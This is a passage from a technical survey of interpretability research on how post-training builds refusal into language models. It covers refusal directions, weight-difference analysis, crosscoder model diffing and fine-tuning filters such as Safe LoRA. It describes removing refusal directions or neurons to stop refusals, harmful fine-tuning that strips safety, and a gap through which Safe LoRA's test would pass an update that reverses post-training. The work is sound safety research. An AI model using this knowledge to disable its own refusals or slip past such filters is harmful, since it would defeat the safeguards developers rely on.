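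**Removing the main directions.** The team then mixed harmful examples into the mathematics data, making up a fifth of the total, and tried to filter out the harm by keeping only $P_k^{\perp}\Delta_T$. Harmfulness and mathematical skill fell together. In Llama 2 7B, removing the top half of the directions lowered the harm score from 3.08 to 2.15 and mathematics accuracy from 30 to 25 percent. Removing a random half gave exactly the same two figures, so the filter worked by undoing part of the training without selecting the harmful part.

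**Comparing the updates with each other.** A safety subspace might still exist somewhere outside the main directions of $\Delta$. To check, Ponkshe and colleagues took the main directions of two weight changes, as the columns of $Q_1$ and $Q_2$, and calculated

$$\text{overlap} = \frac{\lVert Q_1^{\top}Q_2\rVert_F^2}{\min(k_1,k_2)},$$

where $k_1$ and $k_2$ are the numbers of directions and the numerator is the sum of the squared entries. The overlap is 0 if the two sets are at right angles and 1 if one contains the other. Post-training adds refusals and harmful training removes them, so these two changes should overlap most if both act on a common safety subspace. They were never the most similar pair, in any layer of any model. Harmful training and mathematics training often overlapped more.

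Some of the similarity between harmful training and mathematics training may come from their shared setup. Both started from the same instruct checkpoint and used the same short training procedure, while the developer's post-training started from the base model and was far longer.

**Comparing activations.** Finally, they ran 5,000 mathematics questions and two sets of 5,000 harmful prompts through the models and compared the main directions of the activations. The two harmful sets sometimes overlapped less with each other than with the mathematics questions. This rules out a large separate region for harmful text, but the method could easily miss a single direction that accounts for little of the total variation, and the refusal direction could be one.

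Two Qwen models kept stable general knowledge scores under the projections and still rarely refused harmless questions, so neither damage to the models nor blanket refusal explains the results. Restricting the projection to one layer at a time didn't produce a separation either.

They also replaced the developer's post-training with their own safety training of the base checkpoint, to get a weight change more specific to safety. The results were similar, but the training was not very successful. It lowered Llama 2 7B's harm score from 4.27 to 3.54, while Meta's chat version scores 1.74. The experiment is therefore a poor test of what thorough safety training would do to the weights, and the evidence against a safety subspace is strongest for the ordinary base-to-instruct difference.

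### The training method may matter

Mou, Zhou and colleagues (2025), in *Decoupling Safety into Orthogonal Subspace*, reached what looks like the opposite conclusion. They trained three instruct models to refuse 4,000 jailbreak prompts, using either LoRA or full fine-tuning. For Llama 3.1 8B they report:

| Training on refusals alone | Jailbreak success (%) | MMLU, general knowledge (%) | MATH-500 (%) |
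|---|---|---|---|
| None | 18.3 | 54.5 | 45.8 |
| LoRA | 0.5 | 53.5 | 45.6 |
| Full fine-tuning | 0.1 | 9.3 | 32.6 |

The fully fine-tuned model often refused harmless requests as well. LoRA gave nearly the same protection with little damage, even though it changed the weights more in most layers.

To explain this, they compared the main input directions of the weight change, $V_\Delta$, with those of the original matrix, $V_0$. The largest entry of $V_\Delta^{\top}V_0$ was typically below 0.1 for LoRA and above 0.4 for full fine-tuning. LoRA's weight change was almost at right angles to the directions the model mainly uses, so it interfered less with existing abilities.

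LoRA's random initialization probably explains part of this result. The input directions of a LoRA update $BA$ come entirely from the matrix $A$, which normally starts with random values. Two random directions in a space of 4,096 dimensions have a typical similarity of about 0.016, and even the largest similarity among many such pairs would usually stay below 0.1. LoRA updates may therefore start out nearly orthogonal to the original weights and stay that way. Random initialization can't be the whole explanation, because LoRA updates trained on finance and code were more similar to the original weights and did more damage.

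Wang, Ma and colleagues (2025), in *Interpretable Safety Alignment via SAE-Constructed Low-Rank Subspace Adaptation*, say that ordinary LoRA consistently does worse than full fine-tuning on safety because safety directions are mixed with unrelated concepts. They used a sparse autoencoder to find more specific features and initialised LoRA from those. On Gemma 2 9B this gave a safety rate of up to 99.6 percent, 7.4 points above full fine-tuning. Different starting models may explain some of the disagreement with Mou and colleagues, whose models could already refuse and only had to strengthen that behaviour.

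These results are compatible with those of Ponkshe and colleagues, because Mou and colleagues compared safety updates only with the original weights. An update can be at right angles to the main directions of those weights and still overlap with other things the model might learn. But the results of Mou and colleagues suggest that whether safety training occupies a separate part of the weights depends partly on how a developer trained for safety. A separate LoRA update for refusals could be fairly easy to isolate. There is less reason to expect a clean separation in the usual weight difference, which comes from long training on many behaviours at once.

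### A point of control is not a place of storage

Most of the apparent conflict disappears once we distinguish where a model controls refusal from where it stores information about harm. Imagine that 100 neurons each respond to a different sign of a harmful request, and one later neuron adds up their outputs and controls whether the model refuses. Switching off the later neuron stops every refusal, but the other 100 still contain nearly all the model's information about harm. A search for small edits that stop refusals will find the later neuron and may miss the other 100.

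Real safety neurons may well be like this. *From Detection to Refusal* (2026) points out that an MLP neuron works on one token position at a time and can't compare different tokens. Any safety signal in it must therefore come from information already in the residual stream, which the neuron transforms or stabilises. Kazemi, Chegini and Safi (2026), in *A Single Neuron Is Sufficient to Bypass Safety Alignment*, report that several neurons can each control refusals and already respond to harmful requests in base checkpoints. If so, post-training may mostly connect an existing signal to refusal, and subtracting the base weights would hide part of the mechanism.

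Wei and colleagues' results fit this reading. Their edit stopped refusals, but freezing the most important safety weights didn't preserve refusals, as we would expect if fine-tuning can bypass a control point. They also tested a different region of the weights from Ponkshe and colleagues. Wei and colleagues excluded everything important for ordinary use before making an edit, while Ponkshe and colleagues tested the largest directions of the weight change from post-training, with nothing excluded. A narrow set of directions that affects refusals could therefore exist even if the largest directions aren't specific to safety.

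An attacker needs only a control point, but a developer who wants to protect safety, or someone who wants to transfer it to another model, needs more. LoX, for example, strengthens only the top few directions of the weight change from safety training. It could work because those directions are influential, even if they aren't specific to safety.

### Experiments that could separate the two

The most common control is a random region of equal size, which both Chen and colleagues and Ponkshe and colleagues used. This comparison can show that a region matters but not that it is specific to safety, because removing most random regions has little effect on any behaviour. A better comparison would use equally influential regions chosen for another behaviour, such as answering in French or following a format. If the safety region is specific to safety, removing it should stop refusals but leave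 the model's French intact, and removing the French region should do the reverse.

Having both the base and instruct checkpoints allows a more direct test of where safety is stored. Researchers could copy only the suspected safety weights from the instruct checkpoint into the base, and separately copy the base's weights for that region into the instruct checkpoint. If the region stores safety, the first model should refuse more than the base does, and the second should be a competent assistant that doesn't refuse. Chen and colleagues ran a similar test by copying activations into a base model, but those activations included the results of the safer model's earlier layers, a problem that copying weights would avoid.

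Retraining an edited model to refuse would show how much of the behaviour remains after the edit. If the model recovers its refusals from a handful of examples, while the base model needs hundreds, the edit probably removed access to the behaviour and left most of it in place. The training examples should cover only a few kinds of harm, and the test should cover others, so that the model can't pass by learning each refusal again.

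The effect of the training method also needs a matched comparison. Researchers could train one base checkpoint on the same refusals with LoRA and with full fine-tuning until both versions are equally safe, then compare each weight change with those from training on mathematics and coding. A LoRA update with random values would show how much of the separation LoRA produces even without training.

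## What changes inside the model between base and instruct

Many base checkpoints already react differently to harmful and harmless requests, and some refuse. Post-training seems to build on this, but in most of the models researchers examined, it also changes how refusal works inside the network. The weight difference contains less of the refusal mechanism when post-training reuses more of what the base model already had.

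### Base models that refuse

Kissane, Krzyzanowski and colleagues (2024), in *Base LLMs refuse too*, gave 100 harmful requests to three base models (Qwen1.5 0.5B, Gemma 2 9B and LLaMA 1 7B, whose chat version is Vicuna) and their chat versions. They formatted each request as a conversation between a user and an assistant, and counted the responses that began with a refusal phrase. On average, the base models refused 48 percent of the harmful requests and the chat models 90 percent. Both groups refused only 3 percent of harmless requests, so the base models weren't refusing indiscriminately.

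The exact rate means little because it varies with the set of requests and with small changes to the prompt. *How Post-Training Reshapes LLMs* (Du, Li and colleagues, 2025) reports 21 percent for the Llama 3.1 8B base on a different set of requests. When Kissane and colleagues used Gemma's official chat format, the base model mostly repeated the request or wrote nonsense, so they altered the format slightly.

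### Chatbot text in the training data

One possible explanation is that the training data for these models included refusals by other chatbots. ChatGPT came out in November 2022, and people soon posted many of its answers online. A base model trained on later web text could learn that assistants often refuse. Outsiders also don't know exactly what Google and Alibaba trained the Gemma and Qwen base models on, and one reader of the post suspected that some so-called base models had received safety training before release.

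LLaMA 1 is a useful check because Meta collected its web data before ChatGPT existed. It still refused about half of the harmful requests, though its refusals were often short and blunt, while Vicuna's were long and moralistic. Kissane later tested Pythia 12B, whose training data are public and also predate ChatGPT, and found that it refused 13 percent. When the prompt began by describing a helpful and polite assistant, Pythia refused every harmful request. However, many of these were what Kissane and colleagues call "incompetent refusals", in which the model says it doesn't understand or can't help. Pythia also wrote a lot of nonsense, and there is no matching figure for harmless requests, so the 100 percent may partly reflect Pythia's inability to do much of anything.

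Leaked chatbot text therefore can't explain all refusals by base models. It may well explain why the refusals of newer base models so closely resemble those of their chat versions. The comparison with LLaMA 1 can't settle this, because LLaMA 1 is also older and weaker.

### The refusal direction before post-training

Researchers normally calculate the refusal direction from a chat model's activations. In an appendix, Arditi and colleagues ran harmful and harmless requests through four base models and compared the activations with the direction from the matching chat model. The similarity was high for harmful requests and low for harmless ones, much as in the chat models. They concluded that the direction exists before post-training, which then repurposes it for refusal.

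This shows that the base model represents the two kinds of request differently along that direction, but it doesn't show that the base model uses the direction to refuse. Kissane and colleagues tested that by adding and removing refusal directions in the base models' activations. Adding one raised refusals of harmful requests to over 88 percent, whether the direction came from the base or the chat model, but it also made the base models refuse harmless requests. Removing the direction from the Qwen and Gemma base models nearly eliminated their refusals. They concluded that post-training mostly reinforces an existing mechanism in these two models.

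LLaMA 1 differed from the other models. Adding a refusal direction made its base model refuse more, but removing one didn't stop the refusals. In Vicuna, which was fine-tuned from LLaMA 1, removing Vicuna's own direction stopped the refusals, but removing the base model's direction didn't. Kissane and colleagues suggest that post-training changed the refusal mechanism more in this model than in the others.

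### Why transfer can work in only one direction

Du and colleagues ran the opposite transfer, from base to instruct, and included the same Gemma and Qwen models. They used the same two interventions, removing a direction and adding one. The figures are the percentage of 100 requests that the instruct model refused, counted by keyword:

| Instruct model | Harmful, unedited | Harmful, own direction removed | Harmful, base direction removed | Harmless, own direction added | Harmless, base direction added |
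|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 98 | 1 | 95 | 100 | 8 |
| Gemma 2 9B | 98 | 0 | 87 | 75 | 9 |
| Qwen1.5 0.5B | 85 | 4 | 13 | 68 | 27 |

In Llama and Gemma, the base direction had little effect on the instruct model. Du and colleagues conclude that post-training changes the refusal direction, and that the base direction is of limited use afterwards. They say the same of Qwen, but a drop from 85 to 13 percent is most of the possible effect. The Qwen base model also handled the chat format without trouble, which suggests it had seen a lot of conversation in training. Qwen's base and instruct directions may be closer together than those of the other two models.

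The truthfulness direction, which separates true statements from false ones, was very similar in the Llama base and instruct checkpoints, and the base model's direction controlled the instruct model about as well as the instruct model's own. So the failure with refusal isn't a general problem with moving directions between checkpoints.

A small example shows how both sets of results can be true. Suppose the residual stream has two dimensions and harmless requests sit at (0, 0) in both models. A harmful request produces (3, 0) in the base model, which refuses when the first number is above 2. Post-training adds a second signal, so the same request produces (3, 4) in the instruct model, which now refuses when the second number is above 2. The refusal direction is then (1, 0) in the base model and (0.6, 0.8) in the instruct model.

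| Edit | Result | Number that decides | Refusal? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Add the instruct difference (3, 4) to the base, harmless request | (3, 4) | 3 | yes |
| Remove the instruct direction from the base, harmful request | (1.92, −1.44) | 1.92 | no |
| Add the base difference (3, 0) to the instruct model, harmless request | (3, 0) | 0 | no |
| Remove the base direction from the instruct model, harmful request | (0, 4) | 4 | yes |

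The instruct direction works in the base model because it still contains the old signal, while the base direction lacks the new signal and so fails in the instruct model. The example also fits the appendix by Arditi and colleagues, since the base model's harmful request at (3, 0) has a component of 1.8 along the instruct direction and the harmless request has none.

Nobody has shown that real models work this way. The example also works only if the model doesn't calculate the new signal from the old one. If later layers did so, removing the base direction early enough would eliminate both signals.

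Another result from Du and colleagues suggests that the new signal isn't arbitrary. They took a refusal direction from Tülu 3 SFT, which the Allen Institute for AI trained from the Llama 3.1 base, separately from Meta's post-training. Removing this direction from Meta's instruct model cut refusals from 98 to 36 percent, and adding it made the model refuse 98 percent of harmless requests. Two developers working from the same base had arrived at partly interchangeable directions. Post-training may have used the same features of the base in both cases, though similar refusals in the two training sets could also explain the result.

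### Old features with new triggers

Galichin, Korznikov and colleagues (2026), in *Feature Drift*, argue that post-training mostly changes when existing features become active. They trained sparse autoencoders only on base models and found that the resulting feature dictionaries still described the chat models' activations fairly well. The dictionaries left about 7 to 9 percentage points more of the variation unexplained on chat models and chat text than on the material they were trained on.

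They then tried to rebuild the refusal direction of Gemma 2 2B's chat version from these base features. They chose 64 features that responded more to harmful requests than to harmless ones when the chat model was running, and 64 that did so when the base model was running. Only five features were in both sets. Removing the direction rebuilt from the first set lowered the chat model's share of safe answers from 100 to about 10 percent, the same as removing the true refusal direction. Removing the one rebuilt from the second set lowered it only to about 70 percent. Adding the first rebuilt direction made the model refuse about half of harmless requests, while adding the second made it refuse almost none.

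Harmful requests activate one set of features in the base model and a largely different set in the chat model, so a direction measured in the base misses most of what the chat model uses. This helps explain the asymmetry. It also supports the idea of recruitment, because every feature came from a dictionary that was not trained on the chat model's activations.

This support is weaker than it sounds, though. The dictionary has 65,536 features in a space of a few thousand dimensions, so some combination of them will partly match almost any direction. The best reconstruction had a cosine similarity of 0.51 with the true direction, so it captured only about a quarter of the true direction's squared length, and the rest could be new.

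The strongest evidence that post-training creates a new refusal mechanism comes from Olmo 3. In *Refusal Reads Only a Slice of What the Model Knows*, Reblitz-Richardson (2026) measured a cosine similarity of just 0.155 between the refusal directions of the base and instruct checkpoints. That is low, though above chance, since 95 percent of comparable random directions scored below 0.070. The measurement was very stable when repeated on different halves of the data. Over 13 checkpoints late in pre-training, the base model's direction settled into its final form without moving closer to the instruct model's. Reblitz-Richardson concludes that post-training largely builds the refusal mechanism afresh.

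The same study tracked directions that separate moral from neutral text. By the end of pre-training, these were almost identical to those in the finished base model, with a similarity of 0.999, which the paper compares with the 0.155. A fairer comparison uses the change during post-training, when the similarity for the moral directions fell to 0.757, still far above 0.155. Chat format may account for some of the gap, because refusal in the instruct model is determined at a special token that the Olmo 3 base never learned to use.

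Olmo 3 seems to refuse requests because it detects harm in them, drawing little on its broader representation of morality. Reblitz-Richardson swapped parts of the activations between matched requests and found that about three quarters of what drives refusal lies outside the moral directions. But this test covered 42 pairs of requests in one model, and a similar check on Llama suggested its refusals draw on broader moral content.

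The changes inside the model may also depend on how the developer trains it to refuse, so they may differ between instruct checkpoints. In *Beyond Shallow Alignment*, Nguyen, Dras and Naseem (2026) trained Llama 3.1 8B, Gemma 2 9B and Qwen3 8B with three methods. Training on reasoning that justifies each safety decision produced a distinct kind of refusal computation in all three models.

The most plausible reading of these results is that models learn to recognise harmful requests mainly in pre-training, and that post-training connects this recognition to refusal in a new and much stronger way. A low similarity between two directions is compatible with this, because it shows that the signal changed but doesn't show that its inputs changed. The weight difference would then contain the connection but only part of the recognition. This may be why adding refusals to a base model takes so few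 examples.

### How a crosscoder compares two models

All of these studies started from a behaviour the researchers already wanted to examine. In model diffing, researchers try to find what training changed without knowing in advance where to look. The best-known tool for this is the crosscoder, which Lindsey and colleagues at Anthropic introduced in 2024. It extends the sparse autoencoder to two models at once.

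Training one starts with paired activations. Researchers run the same text through the base and chat models and record the residual stream vector of each token at the same layer, which gives $h^{\text{base}}(x)$ and $h^{\text{chat}}(x)$. An encoder reads both vectors and produces one shared list of feature strengths $f_1(x), f_2(x), \dots$, nearly all of them zero. Each feature $j$ has two vectors, one for each model, and a decoder uses them to rebuild the original activations:

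$$h^{\text{base}}(x) \approx \sum_j f_j(x)\,d_j^{\text{base}} + b^{\text{base}}, \qquad h^{\text{chat}}(x) \approx \sum_j f_j(x)\,d_j^{\text{chat}} + b^{\text{chat}}.$$

The $b$ terms are constants. Training reduces the error of both reconstructions while keeping few features active at a time. This limit on active features makes many of them interpretable. For example, one might respond to Python code and another to questions about the model's feelings.

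Because the strengths are shared, a feature is active on the same text for both models, but its two vectors can have different lengths. If a feature helps to rebuild only the chat model's activations, its base vector should shrink to zero. The usual measure is

$$\Delta_{\text{norm}}(j) = \frac{1}{2}\left(1 + \frac{\lVert d_j^{\text{chat}}\rVert - \lVert d_j^{\text{base}}\rVert}{\max(\lVert d_j^{\text{chat}}\rVert, \lVert d_j^{\text{base}}\rVert)}\right).$$

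The score is 0.5 when the two lengths are equal and 1 when the base length is zero. In *Overcoming Sparsity Artifacts in Crosscoders to Interpret Chat-Tuning*, Minder, Dumas and colleagues (2025) call a feature chat-only if its score is above 0.9, shared if it is between 0.4 and 0.6, and base-only if it is below 0.1.

### Features that only look new

A feature that is absent from the base will have a base vector of zero. Minder and colleagues found that the reverse often isn't true. The original crosscoder keeps features sparse with this penalty:

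$$\sum_j f_j(x)\left(\lVert d_j^{\text{base}}\rVert + \lVert d_j^{\text{chat}}\rVert\right).$$

It can produce false chat-only features in two ways.

In complete shrinkage, the base model has the feature but only weakly, and the penalty pushes its vector to zero. Suppose that a feature is active with strength 1, and that the ideal length of its vector is 4 in the chat model and 0.3 in the base. If each unit of length costs $\lambda$, the base length $d$ minimises

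$$(0.3 - d)^2 + \lambda d,$$

which gives $d = 0.3 - \lambda/2$. With $\lambda = 0.6$ the base length is exactly zero, while the chat length only falls from 4 to 3.7. The crosscoder then labels the feature chat-only even though the base has it too.

In latent decoupling, both models have the concept but the crosscoder stores it separately for each. One shared feature with a length of 1 in each model adds 2 to the penalty when it is active. A chat-only feature and a base-only feature, each with a length of 1, also add 2 in total, so the crosscoder may well learn the misleading pair instead. Minder and colleagues found chat-only and base-only features that pointed in exactly the same direction.

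To detect these errors they developed a check called Latent Scaling. It takes the chat vector of a supposedly chat-only feature and finds the multiple $\beta$ of it that best fits the base model's activations, then does the same for the chat model's. The ratio

$$\nu_j = \frac{\beta_j^{\text{base}}}{\beta_j^{\text{chat}}}$$

is near 0 if the feature is really absent from the base and near 1 if it is equally present in both. Calculating the ratio separately for what the crosscoder rebuilt and what it missed also identifies the cause. A feature lost to shrinkage turns up in the part that was missed, and a decoupled one turns up in the reconstruction, where other features are standing in for it.

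Minder and colleagues applied this to the base and chat versions of Gemma 2 2B. The original kind of crosscoder produced 3,176 chat-only features, most of which failed the check. They then trained a crosscoder with BatchTopK, a rule that keeps a fixed number of the strongest features in each batch of text and sets the others to zero. This rule doesn't penalize a vector's length, so training doesn't push a weak base vector to zero. It also discourages duplicates, because two features count twice toward the fixed number. Most of the new crosscoder's chat-only features passed the check.

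### The refusal features that survived

Several of the surviving features concern refusal, and they have different triggers. One responds to requests for harmful instructions. Another responds to stereotypes about groups of people, but not at all to a question about building a bomb. Others respond to false claims by the user, questions about the model's own experiences, or requests that lack necessary information. This fits the evidence that models have many related reasons for refusing, and a single refusal direction could not show these differences.

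To test whether the chat-only features affect behaviour, Minder and colleagues added them to the base model's activations and passed the result through the remaining layers of the chat model. They then measured how far the output probabilities were from the chat model's own. Adding the half of the features with the highest $\Delta_{\text{norm}}$ closed 50 percent of the gap over the first few tokens of a response, where refusals usually begin, compared with 6 percent for the other half. In the original crosscoder, a high $\Delta_{\text{norm}}$ didn't predict a larger effect.

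About 40 percent of the chat-only features are active mainly on the special tokens that mark turns in a conversation. Copying the chat model's activations at those tokens alone did at least as well as adding the top half of the features. So much of what post-training changed in this model takes effect at the tokens that make up the chat format.

Over whole responses, the part of the activations that the crosscoder failed to reconstruct held at least as much of the difference in behaviour as the part it captured. Minder and colleagues examined mainly the middle layers of small models. They also say that the method can't distinguish a feature that post-training created from an old one that now responds to different text. A chat-only refusal feature is therefore consistent with both views of where refusal comes from. Galichin and colleagues would describe many such features as old ones with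 new triggers.

### Finding small changes

Post-training changes so much that a crosscoder has plenty to find. A narrow round of fine-tuning may change only a few rare features, and an ordinary crosscoder tends to ignore these because they hardly affect its reconstruction error. Kassem, Jiralerspong and colleagues (2026), in *Delta-Crosscoder*, reserve most of the dictionary for features that differ between the models. They add a term that makes these features predict the change in activations:

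$$\left\lVert \big(h^{\text{tuned}} - h^{\text{start}}\big) - \sum_{j \in R} f_j\,\big(d_j^{\text{tuned}} - d_j^{\text{start}}\big)\right\rVert^2,$$

where $R$ is the set of reserved features. They also train on responses written by each of the two models, because the effects of fine-tuning are easier to see there.

Kassem and colleagues tested the method on ten models that researchers had deliberately given a hidden belief, preference or bad habit. In all ten, at least one of the three highest-ranked features controlled the new behaviour. An earlier variant that reserves features for shared concepts succeeded on six, and ordinary BatchTopK crosscoders succeeded on no more than five. When Kassem and colleagues compared two identical copies of a model, no feature stood out, so the method doesn't seem to show differences where none exist.

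Six of the ten models had learned to give bad advice about money, health or sport, and had become more harmful in general as a result. In these models, the method found one feature for the harmful behaviour and another for refusal. Strengthening the refusal feature made the model decline even harmless questions, and weakening it made the model answer dangerous ones. Both features also worked in the model before fine-tuning, so this is another case of training using something that was already there.

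Most of these tests started from an instruct model, so they provide little evidence of how well the method would distinguish a pre-trained base from its instruct version. In a rival method that uses no dictionary, an AI agent examines activation differences and questions the model. This method did about as well overall and better on one type of hidden preference.

Subtracting the weights of these models would also show exactly which weights had changed, but not that the change concerned cake recipes or refusals. A crosscoder links a change to the text that triggers it, and gives researchers a direction they can strengthen or weaken to test that link.

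### Comparing models that can't be subtracted

Weight subtraction is impossible when two models have different layouts. A crosscoder can still compare them, because the two vectors of a feature can have different numbers of dimensions. In *Cross-Architecture Model Diffing with Crosscoders*, Jiralerspong and Bricken (2026) used a crosscoder to compare models from different developers. They divided its dictionary into shared features and features exclusive to each model. For each exclusive feature, they fixed the other model's vector at zero.

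A comparison of OpenAI's GPT-OSS-20B with a DeepSeek model revealed a feature that the researchers hadn't known to look for, which controls refusals to reproduce copyrighted text. Strengthening it made GPT-OSS refuse, on copyright grounds, to give a recipe for a peanut butter and jelly sandwich. Weakening it stopped the copyright refusals, but the model then mostly made up text instead of reciting the real work.

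Jiralerspong and Bricken recommend the method as a first screening before other tests. Most of the features it marked as exclusive to one model didn't correspond to any meaningful difference in behaviour, and some of the interesting ones appeared in only some training runs. In a simulation where they knew the right answer, the method found more of the truly exclusive features than ordinary crosscoders did, but usually also produced more false ones. It is less promising for comparing base models with their fine-tuned versions. In early trials on such pairs, it produced "mirror features", a problem known from earlier crosscoders. Jiralerspong and Bricken leave the cause to future work.

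## Using the pair to protect and audit safety training

The weight difference can also help protect refusals. A company that fine-tunes models for customers can use it to filter each customer's update, and a developer can strengthen part of it before release. Filtering only helps if whoever controls the fine-tuned model wants it to be safe. A defence built into published weights has to withstand deliberate attacks, which is much harder. Model hubs also compare weights, usually against the official instruct checkpoint, to check whether a third party has tampered with a model.

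### Filtering a fine-tuning update

Safety vectors repair a fine-tuned model by adding something to it. Hsu, Lin and colleagues (2024), in *Safe LoRA*, change the fine-tuning update itself. For each weight matrix they calculate the difference $V = W_{\text{instruct}} - W_{\text{base}}$. The standard projection onto the output directions of $V$ is

$$\hat C = V(V^{\top}V)^{-1}V^{\top},$$

but they mostly use a version that is about 250 times faster to calculate:

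$$C = \frac{VV^{\top}}{\lVert V\rVert_F},$$

where $\lVert V\rVert_F$ is the square root of the sum of the squared entries. If $\Delta W$ is the LoRA update to the same matrix, Safe LoRA measures the cosine similarity between $\Delta W$ and $C\Delta W$, treating each as one long vector. When the similarity is below a threshold $\tau$, it replaces the update:

$$\Delta W_{\text{new}} = \begin{cases} C\,\Delta W & \text{if } \cos(\Delta W,\, C\,\Delta W) < \tau,\\ \Delta W & \text{otherwise.}\end{cases}$$

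Hsu and colleagues' hypothesis is that fine-tuning weakens safety when it moves the weights in directions unlike those of post-training.

The fast version isn't a true projection. It favours the directions that post-training changed most, but it also shrinks the whole update by an amount that depends on the size of $V$. Suppose $V$ is a 2 by 2 matrix with 0.4 and 0.3 on the diagonal and zeros elsewhere. Its columns span the whole space, so the standard projection changes nothing. The fast version divides $VV^{\top}$ by 0.5, which gives a matrix with 0.32 and 0.18 on the diagonal, so an update of (0.1, 0.1) becomes (0.032, 0.018).

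The similarity test also gives an update and its exact opposite the same score, because reversing $\Delta W$ also reverses $C\Delta W$. An update that undoes post-training along post-training's main directions could therefore pass, even though this seems to be exactly the kind of update a safety filter should catch.

Safe LoRA still did well in Hsu and colleagues' experiments on the 7B chat version of Llama 2 and the 8B instruct version of Llama 3. The table gives attack success rates, counted by keyword:

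| Fine-tuning data | Model | Original (%) | Fine-tuned (%) | With Safe LoRA (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100 harmful examples | Llama 2 | 3.0 | 95.8 | 3.0 |
| 100 harmful examples | Llama 3 | 7.3 | 94.9 | 6.4 |
| 1,000 dialogue summaries and 100 harmful examples | Llama 2 | 3.0 | 45.5 | 8.8 |
| 1,000 dialogue summaries and 100 harmful examples | Llama 3 | 6.4 | 20.6 | 10.3 |
| 50,000 ordinary instructions | Llama 2 | 3.0 | 86.7 | 6.7 |

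In the tests with only harmful examples, Safe LoRA projected every matrix that the fine-tuning had changed. Llama 2 ended up with almost the same safety and conversation scores as the original, as we would expect if the projection had erased most of the update. The mixed data are a better test, because the model also learned something useful from them. Fine-tuning raised Llama 2's score for summaries from 34 to 50.7, and the score was still 49.8 after Safe LoRA, which replaced only about 11 percent of the updates. For Llama 3, it had to replace about 35 percent.

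The method can work without a published base model. Hsu and colleagues got almost the same results when they replaced the base checkpoint with a copy of the chat model that they had trained on harmful examples. They concede that an attacker who knows about the method might find a way around it.

### Softer filters

Djuhera, Kadhe and colleagues (2025), in *SafeMERGE*, keep Safe LoRA's test but change what happens to an update that fails it. They train a second LoRA on harmful requests paired with safe answers, which gives a safe update $\Delta W_s$ for every matrix. Where the fine-tuning update $\Delta W_f$ fails the test, they blend the two:

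$$\Delta W_{\text{merged}} = \alpha\,\Delta W_f + (1-\alpha)\,\Delta W_s.$$

The safe LoRA doesn't depend on the task, so a developer can train it once and reuse it. Djuhera and colleagues compared this approach with the Safe LoRA method and with averaging the fine-tuned model and the instruct checkpoint. Each cell of the table gives the percentage of harmful answers on the DirectHarm set, followed by accuracy on school mathematics, the task the models were fine-tuned on.

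| Model | Original | Fine-tuned | Averaged | Safe LoRA | SafeMERGE |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 2 7B | 5.0 / 22.7 | 27.8 / 27.4 | 9.5 / 25.9 | 10.2 / 26.2 | 7.5 / 27.0 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 11.3 / 73.8 | 28.3 / 78.2 | 13.5 / 77.1 | 15.1 / 77.9 | 8.8 / 78.5 |
| Qwen2 7B | 18.2 / 58.4 | 25.3 / 70.1 | 17.4 / 69.3 | 22.3 / 74.4 | 8.2 / 72.9 |
| Qwen2.5 7B | 14.2 / 54.6 | 22.1 / 77.0 | 17.7 / 65.7 | 19.4 / 78.1 | 10.1 / 78.4 |

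Averaging gave slightly safer models than Safe LoRA in every row, and it needs no base checkpoint. Safe LoRA preserved more mathematical ability, especially on Qwen2.5, so choosing which updates to change does seem to help. SafeMERGE was the safest of the three, but some of that safety must come from the new safety training. SafeMERGE made three of the four models safer than the original instruct checkpoint, and the weight difference contains only changes from the developer's post-training. The main comparison also did not test whether the models refuse more harmless requests.

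Marchenko Breneur, Danilov and colleagues (2026), in *CSULoRA*, replace the threshold with gradual shrinking. They use singular value decomposition to find the main output and input directions of $V$, enough to account for 95 percent of its squared size. They then split each LoRA update into four parts, depending on whether it writes along the main output directions and whether it reads along the main input directions. They keep the part that does both and multiply each of the others by

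$$\frac{1}{1+\lambda_b}, \qquad \lambda_b = \frac{E_b}{E_{\text{both}} + 0.05\,E_{\text{total}}},$$

where $E$ is the squared size of a part. Suppose the part that does both has a squared size of 2, the two mixed parts have 1 each and the part that does neither has 6. The denominator is then 2.5, so CSULoRA multiplies the mixed parts by 0.71 and the last part by 0.29. The more an update lies outside the directions of post-training, the more it shrinks.

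They fine-tuned two models on 19,000 ordinary instructions mixed with 1,000 unsafe examples:

| Model | Measure | Original | Ordinary LoRA | Safe LoRA | CSULoRA |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.2 3B | Attack success (%) | 2.7 | 60.6 | 62.1 | 1.7 |
| Llama 3.2 3B | Instruction-following (IFEval) | 73.6 | 83.0 | 80.9 | 79.2 |
| Gemma 3 4B | Attack success (%) | 2.5 | 48.9 | 4.0 | 1.4 |
| Gemma 3 4B | Instruction-following (IFEval) | 76.5 | 84.4 | 85.1 | 85.8 |

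At its default threshold, Safe LoRA worked well on Gemma and failed completely on Llama. CSULoRA worked on both, but Llama lost some of what it had learned. Marchenko Breneur and colleagues counted refusals by matching phrases and didn't test the models on harmless requests that look dangerous. They describe the directions they protect as only a proxy for safety, and cite the objection that safety subspaces are not distinct.

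### How much depends on the threshold

The right threshold varies between models and experiments. Hsu and colleagues used 0.35 for Llama 2 on the mixed data, while Marchenko Breneur and colleagues found that 0.35 hardly changed their models. The best values for SafeMERGE were between 0.65 and 0.75.

The most detailed test of Safe LoRA's threshold is by Ruellan and Benavides-Prado (2026), in *Preserving Safety During Sequential Fine-Tuning*. They fine-tuned the instruct versions of Mistral 7B and Llama 3 8B on three harmless tasks in a row (code, German summaries and science questions) and applied Safe LoRA afterwards. The figures for the threshold of 0.5 are averages over three task orders:

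| Model | Measure | Original (%) | Fine-tuned (%) | Safe LoRA, $\tau$ = 0.5 (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3 8B | Attack success on HarmBench | 5.8 | 38.3 | 20.3 |
| Llama 3 8B | Refusals of harmless questions | 72.4 | 11.1 | 43.7 |
| Mistral 7B | Attack success on HarmBench | 52.1 | 69.6 | 72.4 |

On Llama, Safe LoRA recovered a little over half of the lost safety, and refusals of harmless questions quadrupled. These questions are deliberately difficult, and the original Llama refused 72 percent of them, so Safe LoRA was restoring the original model's tendency to refuse harmless questions along with its safety. Ruellan and Benavides-Prado nevertheless consider the increase in refusals a substantial drawback.

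On Mistral, the filter didn't help at this threshold. In a separate run with one task order, the attack success rate was 77.5 percent at a threshold of 0.1, 72.9 at 0.3, 77.5 at 0.5 and 50.4 at 1.0. A threshold of 1.0 replaces every update, and the rate there was close to the original model's 52.1 percent. This could again mean that the filter had erased most of the fine-tuning. Ruellan and Benavides-Prado didn't test the model on the three tasks after filtering, so it's unclear whether it could still do them.

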